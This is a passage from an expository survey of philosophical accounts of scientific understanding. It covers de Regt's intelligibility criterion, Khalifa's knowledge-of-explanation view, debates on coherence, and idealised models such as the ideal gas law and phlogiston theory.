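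Scientists seem able to reason with some loose theories. For example, the idea that losses hurt people more than equal gains please them suggests that investors will cling to shares that have fallen in price, and a psychologist can see this without calculating anything. By contrast, the idea that a designer made the human eye doesn't indicate whether the eye should have a blind spot. De Regt and his colleagues concede in 2026, however, that most psychological theories yield unclear predictions, so this defence covers only the better ones.

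Neuroscience raises a different problem, because it has many models and hardly any fundamental theories. One popular model represents the brain as a network in which most connections are short and a few are long. A neuroscientist can tell from the model that cutting the long connections would force many signals onto slower routes. She seems to understand something, but it isn't clear which theory she is using. Daniel Kostić and Khalifa therefore suggested in 2025 that de Regt's test should apply to scientific representations of any sort, not only theories. De Regt and colleagues welcome this as a partial revision but doubt that it will cover all of biology, because natural history uses exact calculations so little that reasoning without them is no achievement.

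Zhao and Wang, in *Experiments and Phenomenological Laws in Scientific Understanding*, argue more generally that people can gain explanatory understanding without a theory, including from phenomenological laws, which describe regularities but not what lies behind them. The rule that the pressure of a sealed gas rises with its temperature is one such law. A cook who knows it has a reason not to put a closed tin in a hot oven. But someone who knows only the rule couldn't say why heat raises the pressure in the tin, and de Regt's example works because the kinetic theory explains this.

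Khalifa's last objection concerns the flagpole and its shadow, the old counterexample to Hempel. Inferring a taller pole from a longer shadow looks like the sort of qualitative reasoning that de Regt admires, so de Regt has to say whether the shadow explains the height. He answers that in some contexts it does. Bas van Fraassen described one in a 1980 story about a man who builds a tower to the exact height at which its shadow will cover a terrace at sunset. But it is the man's plan that explains the tower's height, and he had the plan before the tower cast any shadow.

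Khalifa thought that de Regt did not need to defend the claim that the shadow explains the height. De Regt's criterion does not imply that every consequence of a theory explains something. He could use a theory of explanation to determine whether the shadow does, and use intelligibility only to determine whether a genuine explanation gives understanding. Since he already accepts several theories of explanation, this would change his account little. Lawler sees a related problem, that the test for intelligibility commits de Regt to saying that someone can gain understanding by citing a mere correlation. Lawler would avoid this by treating the ability to foresee consequences as a sign that a theory is intelligible, not as a condition for it.

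### Can a standard that varies exclude anything?

The demand for intelligible theories may seem empty if a theory becomes intelligible to anyone who learns to use it. De Regt addressed this worry in 2019 by distinguishing prescriptive norms, which tell scientists what to do, from evaluative norms, which help people judge what scientists have done. He admits that his account gives scientists little advice about which theory to choose, but he thinks anyone can use it to judge whether a particular group understood something, given the skills and standards of its time.

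He applies this to eighteenth-century chemistry, where the theory of phlogiston competed with Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen. Chemists who believed in phlogiston wanted to explain the properties of substances, and they could say why metals are all shiny and easy to hammer into shape, which Lavoisier could not. They had no agreed explanation of why metals gain weight when they turn to powder in a fire. This question was central for Lavoisier, who cared about weights and about what substances are made of, and he answered that the metal takes up oxygen from the air. De Regt would not have told a chemist of the 1780s which theory to work with. He concludes that each side understood some things about combustion, and that it is difficult to say which understood more.

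So intelligibility excludes some theories, but only for particular people at a particular time. De Regt believes that no theory is unintelligible in itself, although he allows that some may be too complex for any human mind. Requiring intelligibility makes sense as advice to someone choosing a tool, but it is less helpful against a community that has become skilled at using a bad theory. An experienced astrologer can tell without calculation what a given position of Mars is supposed to bring. De Regt can deny that she understands people's fortunes only because her forecasts fail, so astrology is excluded by empirical adequacy rather than by intelligibility.

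Lawler asks who has to do the understanding. De Regt insists that understanding involves a person, but his criterion for understanding a phenomenon requires only that an explanation exist, without saying who must have access to it. The gap is easy to miss because he is mainly interested in scientific communities. De Regt and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation of a massive black hole tearing a star apart. Astronomers wanted to know why some of these events give off visible and ultraviolet light, and the simulation showed gas from the star forming a bubble whose surface is at about the right temperature. The computer did the exact calculations, but astrophysicists still have to see how the model's assumptions lead to the bubble. Some do this by imagining the gas as it moves, and others prefer a mathematical derivation. If only one member of the team can see the connection, de Regt's criterion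 doesn't settle whether the team understands the light, let alone whether astrophysicists in general do.

De Regt also says that understanding comes in degrees, but neither of his criteria gives a way to measure them. One could count the consequences a scientist can foresee, but Lawler thinks it more natural to look at the content of the explanation, since a richer explanation might give more understanding, as the chemist's does in Grimm's example of the onions.

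## Khalifa from 2012 to 2017: understanding as scientific knowledge of an explanation

In *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?*, Khalifa (2012) argued that older ideas about explanation could replace the accounts of understanding by Grimm, de Regt and Dieks without loss. Grimm holds that understanding requires the ability to foresee how a change in one thing would change another, but Woodward had already made such what-if questions central to his theory of explanation. De Regt requires scientists to see what follows from a theory, but Hempel had written in 1965 that an explanation gives insight into how an event fits a system of laws.

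De Regt described a student who memorises Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, but can't use it to explain why a jet flies. He concluded that understanding requires skill as well as knowledge. Khalifa replied that even if de Regt was right, the student lacked only the ability to make deductions, and he questioned whether anyone needs a theory of understanding to know that.

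Khalifa sketched an alternative with three conditions. The owner of the fridge understands why it stopped if she knows that the breaker tripped, that the fridge stopped, and what connects the two, which is that the breaker cut off the fridge's power. In *EMU Defended*, Khalifa later stressed that he had been agnostic about whether this sketch was accurate. He had used it to challenge de Regt and others to say what it left out.

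The charge is fairly persuasive as a claim about where the ideas came from. But Woodward's theory describes what an explanation contains, and a person can be given an explanation without being able to use it. To show that nothing is missing, Khalifa needed to say what it takes to know an explanation.

### Knowing more of an explanation, and knowing it better

He did this in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), which compares degrees of understanding. Other things being equal, one person understands why something is so better than another in either of these cases:

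- She grasps its explanatory nexus more completely.
- Her grasp of the nexus is closer to scientific knowledge.

The explanatory nexus of a fact is the set of all its correct explanations, together with the relations among them. The sky is blue partly because air molecules scatter blue light, which has a short wavelength, in all directions. Its colour also depends on the mixture of colours in sunlight, the absorption of violet light high in the atmosphere, and how the human eye works. An atmospheric physicist who knows all this has a better understanding of why the sky is blue than a first-year student who knows only about scattering.

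The relations matter because two people may know the same causes and still differ in how they think the causes are connected. If a frost and a burst pipe both help to explain a flooded kitchen, someone who sees that the frost burst the pipe understands the flood better than someone who thinks the two contributed separately. Some correct explanations are also better than others. Oxygen helps to explain every house fire, but it is rarely the best explanation because it is also present in houses that don't catch fire.

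Khalifa says little about what makes an explanation correct. He requires that the explanans make a difference to the explanandum and that the explanation meet the standards of the relevant discipline. Beyond that, readers can supply their own theory of explanation.

Minimal understanding is at the bottom of the scale. A person has it if she believes that one thing explains another and this is approximately true. The driver who believed the mechanic about his ignition switch has that much. Ideal understanding, which nobody could improve on, is at the top. How far up the scale someone has to be before we say that she "understands" depends on the context. For example, Khalifa knows little more about why his car moves than that he presses the gas pedal. He thinks it is true to say that he understands why it moves when he is on the roads of Vermont, but false to say so in a repair shop.

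This handles the driver and Grimm's cook with the onions well, because Khalifa doesn't have to decide whether they really understand. But if one person has a very accurate explanation with little evidence for it, and another has a less accurate one with good evidence, Khalifa accepts that there may be no answer to which of them understands better.

### Three steps towards a safe belief

The second way to understand better depends on what Khalifa means by scientific knowledge of an explanation. In *Must Understanding Be Coherent?*, he describes how scientists usually get this knowledge, a process he calls scientific explanatory evaluation. They first consider the plausible explanations of a phenomenon, then compare them using evidence that favours some over others. Finally, they form beliefs that fit the comparison, accepting a clear winner, rejecting clear losers, and giving the rest intermediate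 degrees of belief.

A scientist who does this well ends up with a safe belief. Khalifa counts her belief as safe if she would still be right in most situations much like the actual one, and in all of the very closest ones, when she considers the same explanations and ranks them in the same way on the same evidence. On his definition, she has scientific knowledge only if her belief is safe *because* she evaluated the explanations. A patient whose reliable doctor tells her what caused her ulcer may also have a safe belief, but it is safe because she relied on the doctor.

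Khalifa speaks of *scientific* knowledge because, if scientific understanding were just knowledge of an explanation, anyone who took an expert's word for the explanation would have it. In their review of *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Henk de Regt and Anna Höhl find the phrase odd at first but concede that it avoids this problem.

Khalifa's main example is the discovery of what causes peptic ulcers, sores in the stomach or the first part of the intestine. Through the 1970s medical scientists blamed excess acid and assumed that no bacteria could live in the stomach. Antacids relieved ulcers but did not cure them. In 1983 two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, suggested that bacteria were responsible. The following year they published a study of patients whose stomachs they had examined with an endoscope. Many had gastritis, an inflammation of the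 stomach lining, and their tissue samples contained the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

Marshall and Warren took several steps to rule out other accounts of their results:

| Other account | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something else in the patients' lives caused the gastritis | Asked about animals, travel, diet, dental hygiene and drugs | Only burping was more common in patients with gastritis or bacteria |
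| The pathologist misjudged which samples showed gastritis | Gave the last 40 cases to another pathologist, who didn't know the first gradings | The two agreed in 36 cases on whether there was gastritis, and in 32 on the exact grade |
| Bacteria and ulcers occurred together by chance | Tested the correlation statistically | p = 0.0002 |

They also had patients fast for at least four hours before the examination, used several stains, and tried to grow the bacteria in the laboratory. They explained that the bacteria survive in the stomach by burrowing under its layer of mucus and producing enzymes that neutralise acid. They concluded cautiously, saying that they knew of no other disease in which bacteria and signs of inflammation were so closely related without the bacteria causing harm. Khalifa takes this caution as a further sign that they were fitting their beliefs to the evidence.

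He also thinks the low p-value shows why their belief was safe, but it shows less than he suggests. If bacteria and ulcers were unrelated, a correlation this strong would turn up by chance about twice in 10,000 studies, so it was very unlikely to be a fluke. But the p-value doesn't show which came first, since damaged stomachs might be easier for bacteria to infect. Later studies, including a double-blind trial in 1988, gave doctors a much better answer. They found that ulcers healed more often and came back less often when treatment removed the bacteria. Khalifa mentions these studies, and they support his account better than the p-value does, because they made the explanation safer by testing what happens to ulcers when the supposed cause is gone.

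Someone might still doubt that this sort of evidence improves understanding. Suppose two medical students can both describe how the bacteria damage the stomach, but only one has read the studies that compared this explanation with its rivals. She has better reasons for her belief, but she may not understand ulcers any better. Khalifa can answer that she also knows what ulcers don't depend on. This answer works for the patients' diets, but it is less convincing for the blind regrading, which taught her only about the pathologists.

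### Two readings of Bjorken's scaling

Khalifa's other long example comes from particle physics. In the late 1960s physicists at Stanford fired electrons at protons to find out what was inside them. Physicists describe such a collision by the energy the electron loses and the square of the momentum it transfers. James Bjorken derived mathematically that at high energies a measurement of the proton's structure should depend only on the ratio of these two quantities, rather than on each separately. Doubling both would therefore leave the measurement unchanged, a property physicists call scaling.

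They could follow Bjorken's derivation, but many could not say what it was about. The physicist Emmanuel Paschos complained that "nobody seems to understand what this scaling means". Then Richard Feynman proposed that a proton consists of pointlike particles, which he called partons, and that the electron bounces off one of them. The ratio is the share of the proton's momentum that this parton was carrying. Since a point has no inner structure, hitting it harder reveals nothing new, so the result depends only on the ratio. Physicists later identified partons with quarks.

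Khalifa thinks Bjorken's explanation at first lacked two things that Khalifa's model of understanding requires. It left out the particles that produce scaling, so physicists were missing an important part of the explanatory nexus. They also had too little experimental evidence for the explanation to count as scientific knowledge. Feynman's model added the particles, and physicists then got the evidence by comparing his model with others, including one by J. J. Sakurai, and finding that it did better.

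Khalifa acknowledges that the same history also fits de Regt's account. Feynman gave physicists a picture they could reason with before calculating anything, which in de Regt's terms made the theory intelligible. Khalifa replies that such pictures are only a means of evaluating explanations, which amounts to "good old fashioned hypothesis testing". De Regt and Höhl think this accounts poorly for Paschos, who seems to have wanted to know what scaling meant, not just whether it was true.

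They have a point about Paschos, but Khalifa can say that he was asking for the missing particles. The case can't settle the matter because the parton model gave physicists a new explanation, a useful picture and new tests all at once. The quantum theories of 1925 and 1926 are a better test. Schrödinger soon argued that his waves and Heisenberg's matrices were mathematically equivalent, yet many physicists could do far more with the waves. If the waves also improved their understanding of atoms, it is hard to explain the improvement by additional explanations or better evidence. Khalifa would probably say that the waves made it easier to find and test explanations, and that physicists' understanding improved only when they did so.

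### Is there anything special about grasping?

Grimm and de Regt both think that grasping an explanation takes abilities that someone who merely knows it could lack. Khalifa calls "grasping" a buzzword, and in his model it is only a label for any state that resembles scientific knowledge of some part of the nexus. When philosophers propose a special ability, he argues either that people can understand without it or that knowing the explanation already requires it.

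Newman (2014) had attacked the earlier version of this view in *EMU and inference*. He imagines telling his four-year-old daughter that air pushes harder on the bottom of a plane's wing than on the top, and that this keeps the plane up. She knows what the words mean, remembers the sentences, and believes them because she trusts him. But when he asks how a hang-glider stays up, she has no answer. His philosophy students have forgotten most of their physics, but they see how the difference in pressure produces lift and that a hang-glider must stay up the same way. A few students who know more physics can also work out what would happen if the wing were twice as large.

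Newman thinks the daughter knows the explanation without understanding it, while the philosophy students do understand it. He concludes that understanding requires knowing how to make certain inferences as well as knowing that certain claims are true. He thinks de Regt and Grimm ask for too much, because only the students who know more physics have the problem-solving skills that de Regt and Grimm require.

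Newman's second example is from logic. The sentence "She doesn't own both a cat and a lizard" implies "If she owns a cat, she doesn't own a lizard." Newman says his students' midterm exams prove that a logic student can accept the premise, the conclusion and the textbook rules that connect them, and still fail to see that the two sentences are equivalent.

Khalifa answers that the philosophy students simply know more. They know why both planes and hang-gliders fly, and they know in more detail how the pressure keeps the plane up. He also denies ever excluding abilities. Knowing anything takes some cognitive ability, such as good eyesight or a reliable memory, and knowing an explanation takes the ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. He claims only that understanding requires no abilities beyond these.

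The first answer is weak, because Newman could teach his daughter the extra sentences about hang-gliders, and she could memorise them without seeing why they are true. The second is much better, though it changes the dispute. If knowing an explanation involves being able to tell it from incorrect ones, the daughter doesn't know why planes fly, or knows it very poorly, but Newman needs her to know it fully. He warns against defining knowledge so broadly that it includes understanding, and his logic students are good evidence for this, since they know what each sentence means and still have to work to see the connection.

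By 2017 Khalifa had made his claim about abilities more specific. Believing that one thing explains another requires having the concept of explanation, and he thinks that anyone who has this concept can answer what-if questions. De Regt and Höhl disagree. A student may believe her professor's explanation of an electric circuit and still have no idea what would happen if someone replaced one of its LEDs with a resistor. They conclude that answering what-if questions is a special ability that goes beyond believing or even knowing an explanation.

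Khalifa could reply that she can answer some other question. If the professor said that the second light stays on because it has its own path to the battery, she can presumably say that it would go out if someone cut that path. This gives Khalifa the link he wants between believing an explanation and answering what-if questions. But this ability is very small, and Grimm and de Regt are interested almost entirely in the questions she can't answer. Khalifa needs to show that scientific knowledge would let her answer those too.

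De Regt and Höhl also object that minimal understanding is too weak, since it requires only a true belief and no evaluation, while Khalifa's standard for knowledge is very demanding. This contrast makes it easy for him to conclude that understanding is worth no more than knowledge. They add that he assumes, without argument, that there is nothing interesting to say about grasping itself. If psychologists or neuroscientists discovered something distinctive about grasping, that might undermine his model.

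The complaint about minimal understanding isn't very damaging, because Khalifa can say that we wouldn't ordinarily say someone at the bottom of his scale understands much. The complaint about grasping is partly unfair, since he does argue against the abilities that Grimm, Hills and Pritchard propose. But even if those three proposals fail, another might succeed.

### Understanding a subject as a large amount of understanding why

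Khalifa gives two answers to Kvanvig's example of the electron that is equally likely to go left or right. The first is that a physicist who understands why the system behaves as it does, including why nobody can predict the electron's path, already has a great deal of understanding-why.

The second answer is that chance events may have explanations. Khalifa imagines a diner who always orders eggplant unless he hears that sea bass is on special, in which case he is equally likely to order either. One night he hears about the special and orders the sea bass. Khalifa thinks that hearing about the special explains why the diner ordered sea bass rather than eggplant, even though it made the two equally likely, because he would almost certainly have ordered eggplant otherwise. Similarly, an electron's quantum state might explain why it went left, if a different state would have changed the chances.

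But the same quantum state would have been present if the electron had gone right, and many philosophers think that something that explains either result equally well can't explain why one happened rather than the other. Khalifa replies that if they are right, nothing the physicist knows bears on the difference between left and right, so she doesn't understand that difference in any sense. On his view she still has understanding-why, because she understands why the electron could go either way.

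Khalifa also insists that fair comparisons between kinds of understanding keep the topic the same. Understanding Argentina's economy should be compared with understanding why that economy works the way it does. It can easily seem different in kind from understanding why the economy suffered a crisis in 2001 and 2002, but the crisis is a different topic. When the topic is the same, it is much harder to say what someone who understands why the economy works as it does would be missing.

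Kvanvig would say that she might be missing logical and probabilistic connections. For Khalifa, these add to understanding only if they help a person explain something or tell which of two explanations is better. The fisherman in the harbour town can work out the time of the next high water from the tide's rhythm. By Khalifa's standard, this adds to his understanding only because it helps to explain why the quay will flood tonight. This seems right, since anyone with a printed tide table could get the time without understanding the tides.

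But Khalifa calls this restriction an assumption, and most of his argument depends on it. He admits that mathematics may be the best place to look for exceptions, and his 2017 book covers only empirical matters. Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, rejects the reduction and argues that neither kind of understanding is a form of knowledge.

Khalifa also answers Peter Lipton's earlier argument that people can understand without having an explanation. For example, someone who watches the planets move in a planetarium may see why Mars sometimes appears to go backwards but be unable to put it into words. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa replies that a good explanation is still the ideal, and that people should judge other ways of understanding by how closely they match what such an explanation would provide. He later added that an explanation need not be in words, so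 the planetarium visitor may already have one.

### Does coherence add anything?

Khalifa's remaining target is Kvanvig's idea that understanding involves coherence. Suppose two people both correctly believe that bacteria explain ulcers. The modest version of the idea that Khalifa attacks says that, other things being equal, the person whose belief plays a more central role in a more coherent set of beliefs understands ulcers better.

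He found no explicit argument for this in the work of Kvanvig or of Catherine Elgin, who holds a similar view, so he constructed one for them. The argument is that people who grasp more connections between a fact and other relevant claims understand the fact better. The best explanation of this is that coherence improves understanding, so it probably does.

Khalifa accepts the first step and denies the second, because his own account explains the connections too. A scientist who wants to show that bacteria rather than acid explain ulcers must find evidence that fits the bacterial explanation or counts against the acid one. She makes more connections with each rival explanation she considers and each piece of evidence she uses. Testing explanations this way produces what looks like a web of coherent beliefs.

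He then tries to show that his account does better than Kvanvig's, using four people who all correctly believe that bacteria cause ulcers:

- Andy has heard it from a huge number of independent experts, but he has no idea what their evidence is.
- Betty has asked no experts. She has considered all the serious explanations and studied enough experiments to choose safely between them.
- Charlie has heard it from the same number of fake experts, who by coincidence all invented the same supporting experiment.
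- Doug has studied the same number of experiments as Betty, but he misunderstands experimental design. His errors happen to cancel out, and with one experiment more or fewer he would have got the cause wrong.

Khalifa says that Betty understands ulcers best. Andy has so many experts that his beliefs are more coherent than hers, and Charlie's are at least as coherent as Andy's, so ranking the three by coherence gives the wrong order.

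The case of Andy works against anyone who thinks that all coherence counts, but Kvanvig needn't think so. He requires people to grasp how the information about a subject fits together, and what Andy has learned is mostly about experts. Charlie is more of a problem because he does connect the explanation with a supposed result, but that result is false, and Kvanvig requires most of the information to be true. Kvanvig could say that Doug understands ulcers as well as Betty does. This is the same disagreement about luck as in the Comanche book case, and another example won't settle it.

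Khalifa argues more generally that any demand for coherence is either redundant or extravagant. His account already includes any kind of coherence that scientists use to evaluate explanations, and any other kind adds nothing to understanding. Suppose Eberhard knows everything that Betty knows about ulcers and also speaks German. He can draw many more inferences than she can, since he can translate each of her sentences, but he doesn't understand ulcers any better.

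The philosopher Paul Thagard claimed that scientists accepted the bacterial theory because it was explanatorily coherent, which on his account includes being simple and resembling other good explanations. Khalifa tested this by searching the 27 publications by ulcer researchers that Thagard cited. Words beginning with "simpl" appeared 14 times, but always about things like easy treatments, not simple explanations. "Analog" appeared four times and "cohere" not at all. The researchers reported p-values 96 times.

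These counts show that the researchers didn't talk about coherence, but people seldom name the standards they use. A doctor who rejects an explanation because it conflicts with what else she knows about stomachs is unlikely to write that it failed to cohere. Khalifa grants that scientists might rely on simplicity or analogy without saying so. He asks for an argument that they do, which is reasonable when the claim is about why they accepted a particular theory.

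### What Khalifa leaves out

Ylikoski (2019), in his review of *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, is sympathetic to Khalifa's view but finds it too abstract. Khalifa measures understanding by how much of the explanatory nexus a person grasps, yet he says little about explanation and even less about how explanations are related. Ylikoski thinks this makes it impossible to discuss cases where making an explanation better in one respect makes it worse in another. A short explanation of a recession, for instance, may be easy to apply to other recessions but omit most of what happened in that one.

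Ylikoski also thinks Khalifa dismisses the feeling of understanding too quickly. In *EMU Defended*, Khalifa suggested that an "aha" moment is just a belief, true or false, that one knows an explanation. Ylikoski agrees that the feeling is often wrong, but points out that people rely on it to decide when to keep looking and when they know enough to explain something to others. A doctor who feels that she understands her patient's symptoms may stop ordering tests, so it matters whether she is right. Khalifa's measures specify what she would need to know, but they don't help her recognise that she doesn't know it.

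Khalifa and several colleagues later proposed that cognitive scientists should help test philosophical claims about understanding. They separate three kinds of reasoning that philosophers often treat as one: coming up with possible explanations, evaluating them, and using them to answer what-if questions. De Regt has mostly emphasised the first, Khalifa the second and Grimm the third. Psychologists could test whether people who are good at one of these are usually good at the others. If medical students who had carefully compared explanations of ulcers did no better on what-if questions than students who had memorised the right one, Khalifa would find it much harder to argue that scientific knowledge already includes the abilities Grimm describes.

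## Does understanding need true explanations? Idealised models and abandoned theories

Khalifa ties understanding to knowledge, which requires truth. Yet physicists explain how real gases behave using the model of an ideal gas, whose molecules have no size and do not attract one another. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation. Scientists have also explained a great deal with theories they later gave up, such as the theory that burning things release phlogiston. For two centuries physicists explained the planets' orbits by a force of gravity, which Einstein's theory replaced with the curvature of space and time. If understanding requires truth, it isn't obvious what scientists gained from these explanations.

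The way people talk about understanding suggests that it requires truth. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student who gets a bad grade may say that she *thought* she understood the subject, which takes back her earlier claim. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, use the name "non-factivists" for philosophers who hold that understanding is possible even with a radical departure from the truth. Quasi-factivists disagree, though they tolerate some error. Much of the argument between them is about the ideal gas.

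### Elgin's exchange with Kvanvig

Kvanvig is a quasi-factivist: he allows a historian of the Comanche a few wrong dates as long as everything central to her account is true. Catherine Elgin replied in *Is Understanding Factive?* (2009) that this may suit history but not science, where the falsehoods are often central. An eight-year-old who thinks humans descended from apes is wrong, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape. She still seems to understand evolution better than a child who thinks humans descended from butterflies. Copernicus was wrong to think the earth travels round the sun in a circle, but his theory was a major advance on Ptolemy's.

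Kvanvig answered that people call such views "understanding" as an honour. They talk the same way about "the current state of scientific knowledge", although they expect some of it to turn out false. He agreed with Elgin that philosophers should find out what earns these views the honour, but thought this was a different project from explaining real understanding.

He could have answered more simply. The child is right that humans and apes are related by descent, and Copernicus was right that the earth goes round the sun, so someone who thinks understanding requires truth can credit each of them with understanding what they got right.

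This answer doesn't work for idealisations. Elgin regards the circular orbit as a defect in Copernicus's theory, and Kepler removed it by making the orbit an ellipse. No gas fits the gas model, but physicists do not regard this as a defect, and they do not expect to replace the model with a completely accurate one. Elgin calls idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" because they help people notice facts that would otherwise be hard to see.

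She compares them to paint companies' colour cards. The patches on these cards are ink or dye, not paint, but they match the paint's colour, so a customer can use them to choose a colour for her den. They don't show how well the paint resists fading. Similarly, an ideal gas shares with real gases a relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists can study this relation in the model without the complications that obscure it in a real gas.

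Kvanvig thought the comparison supported his view. A physicist who understands gases through the model has to realise how far it departs from reality and which features of real gases it is meant to capture. If she is right about that, her understanding consists of truths. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that scientists can accept the ideal gas law for some purpose without believing that any gas is ideal, and that a person with that belief would understand gases less well.

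This is a good reply, but its requirement is a little too strong. Elgin remarks that nearly everyone talks as if the patches on the card were samples of paint. A customer who makes this mistake still learns the right colour. She needs to be right about the feature that the card and the paint share, but not about what the card is made of.

### The ideal gas on both readings

It helps to see exactly where the falsehood comes in. Physicists can derive the ideal gas law from a sum over all the states that the gas could be in, called Z. If the molecules ignore one another, each has the whole volume V available to it, wherever the others happen to be. For N molecules at temperature T, this gives

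Z = Vᴺ × f(T)ᴺ

where f(T) depends only on the temperature. The pressure P depends on how quickly the logarithm of Z grows with the volume:

P = kT × d(ln Z)/dV = NkT/V

where k is a constant. The falsehood is in the first equation, because real molecules get in one another's way and attract one another. If physicists take this into account, they get a longer formula, the virial equation:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

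The number B represents how molecules affect one another in pairs, C how they do so in threes, and so on. In an ideal gas these are all zero, and the formula reduces to PV = NkT.

For a mole of carbon dioxide near room temperature, B is about −120 cubic centimetres. At ordinary atmospheric pressure the mole fills about 24,600 cubic centimetres, so B/V is about −0.005 and the pressure is 0.5% lower than the ideal gas law predicts. If someone compresses the gas to a twentieth of that volume, the pressure is about 10% lower than predicted.

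Strevens thinks that scientists use an idealisation to indicate which factors make no difference. *Idealisations in Economics*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, describes his main example, Boyle's law, which says that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature roughly doubles its pressure. In the standard explanation, the molecules never collide. Real molecules collide all the time, but the collisions can't matter to the law, since the explanation succeeds without them. On this reading, a physicist who uses the model correctly learns what the pressure does and does not depend on.

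Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, agrees that the distortions are harmless when they concern things that make no difference, but she thinks they are also useful. Physicists kept the simple law after they had the virial equation. Mentioning the extra terms suggests that they matter, and a student may waste time wondering why they are there. "Too much information is an impediment to understanding," Elgin writes. In her view, a physicist who grasps the simple relation has understood something that the physicist might have missed in the longer, more accurate formula.

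Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, argues more generally that people idealise because human minds are limited and any event has very many causes. Suppose someone leaves a can of hairspray in a car on a sunny day. The car heats up because sunlight enters through the windows more easily than infrared radiation leaves, and the pressure in the can rises with the temperature, roughly as the ideal gas law predicts. Nobody could keep track of everything else that affects the can, so people pick out one causal pattern and simplify the rest. For Potochnik, understanding something means grasping a causal pattern that it really exhibits and that bears on what the person wants to know.

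Elgin dislikes the emphasis on human limits. She says nobody regards calculus as a crutch for weak minds, and she sees no reason to regard models that way. But she agrees that idealisations contribute directly to understanding.

Potochnik disagrees with both Elgin and Strevens about which falsehoods are acceptable. She thinks scientists may misrepresent even things that make a difference. Suppose that dark moths survive better than pale ones, and that over some years they go from 10 in every 100 moths to 83. Natural selection alone would have brought them to about 80, and chance accounts for the rest. Biologists often leave out chance by treating the population as infinite. Potochnik thinks they may do so to understand the effect of selection, as long as chance hasn't overwhelmed it. Strevens seems unable to allow this, since chance made a difference to the result.

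But it affected only the exact number, not the fact that most of the moths are now dark. *Idealisations in Economics* makes the same point about models in general: an influence can be relevant to the exact value of something but not to its rough value. Likewise, the attraction between carbon dioxide molecules hardly matters to why the pressure roughly doubles when the volume halves, but it is the main reason the compressed gas has a pressure 10% below the prediction.

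The case is harder if selection alone would have brought the dark moths to 45 in 100 and chance took them to 55. Someone who leaves out chance can explain why dark moths became much more common, but not why they became a majority. Potochnik would say that this person still understands something about the moths. Strevens could agree, provided that nobody claims the person understands why dark moths became a majority.

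### Does the falsehood itself help anyone understand?

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false part of an idealisation only makes the calculation easier and draws attention to what matters. With more work, physicists could learn the same things from the virial equation by showing that its extra terms are negligible when a gas is thin and hot. The ideal gas law is reliable only because it agrees with the virial equation in those conditions. If the extra terms had stayed large, physicists who used the ideal gas law would have wrongly concluded that molecules don't affect one another enough to matter. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that only the approximately true parts of an idealised model have epistemic value, meaning value for reaching truth or understanding.

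Sullivan and Khalifa answer the objection that a falsehood has epistemic value if a person would not have reached the truth without it. They imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that the gas particles are conscious beings who have banished him. The pretence leads them to a truth, but crediting it with epistemic value seems odd. Most people would rather credit the sound reasoning that someone else could use to reach the same conclusion.

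Potochnik and Elgin could reply that scientists are not in such an odd position, since a simplified model is sometimes the only one that anyone can follow. Sullivan and Khalifa grant that this happens. They call a model legible if people can understand its content, and they accept that scientists cannot use an illegible model to understand the world. They deny only that legibility has epistemic value.

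De Regt would disagree, because he thinks scientists need theories they can use. But by this stage both sides accept that a falsehood may be indispensable to a person's understanding, and they disagree about how to classify its value. Khalifa has held both views. In earlier work with Doyle and colleagues, he assumed that easier calculation and drawing attention to what matters are valuable as a means to understanding.

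A better example for Sullivan and Khalifa is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated cities. Schelling imagined a board with two kinds of residents, who move if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although nobody set out to segregate it. Everyone in the model can afford to move and is free to, whereas Baltimore once had laws prohibiting integration. Researchers later surveyed people about the neighbours they wanted, used the answers in more realistic models, and found that such preferences can contribute to segregation. Without this evidence, Schelling's model would show how a city could become segregated, but not why any actual city did.

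This argument assumes that scientists can check an idealised model against something more accurate. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think philosophers' standard picture of these checks is too idealised, and that physicists can justify using a model without fully reversing its false assumptions. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* raises a more serious objection, that scientists can't divide many of their best models into an accurate part and a harmlessly distorted part. If so, neither Strevens nor Sullivan and Khalifa can explain how those models help.

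The gas law resembles such a model because its derivation depends on the false assumption from the first line, but the virial equation shows how large an error the assumption causes. Without such an equation, scientists need another way to find out whether the distortion matters. The same is true of surrogate models, simple models that people fit to imitate complicated ones.

### Priestley's candle and Newton's force

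The four accounts differ on what must be true for someone to understand something. The table shows what they imply about Joseph Priestley, who discovered oxygen but believed in phlogiston, and about the possibility that today's theories are false too.

| | What has to be right | Did Priestley understand burning? | If today's theories are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig | Everything central to the subject | No, though he understood phlogiston theory | Scientists have only honorary understanding where the false claims are central |
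| Grimm | The dependence that the person grasps | Only where he grasped a real dependence | Scientists still understand the real dependences they have found |
| Khalifa | "This explains that" must be approximately true | He was only on the right track | It depends on how close to the truth the explanations are |
| De Regt | The explanation must fit what people observe, and scientists must be able to use the theory | In part | Scientists can still understand |

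Baumberger gives the same answer as Kvanvig, and Elgin was also willing to concede that phlogiston chemists did not understand combustion. So non-factivists need not argue that these chemists understood it.

But the answer is too simple for Priestley. He thought a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air has absorbed as much phlogiston as it can hold. He could predict that the candle would burn longer in a bigger jar, and that fresh air would let someone light it again. A flame does depend on its supply of fresh air, and Priestley could answer what-if questions about this dependence, so on Grimm's account he understood something about why the candle went out. He didn't understand what the air contributes, because he thought it took something from the flame, when it actually supplies oxygen. The rest of what Priestley had was what Grimm has called "subjective understanding", a grasp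 of how claims fit together whether or not they are true.

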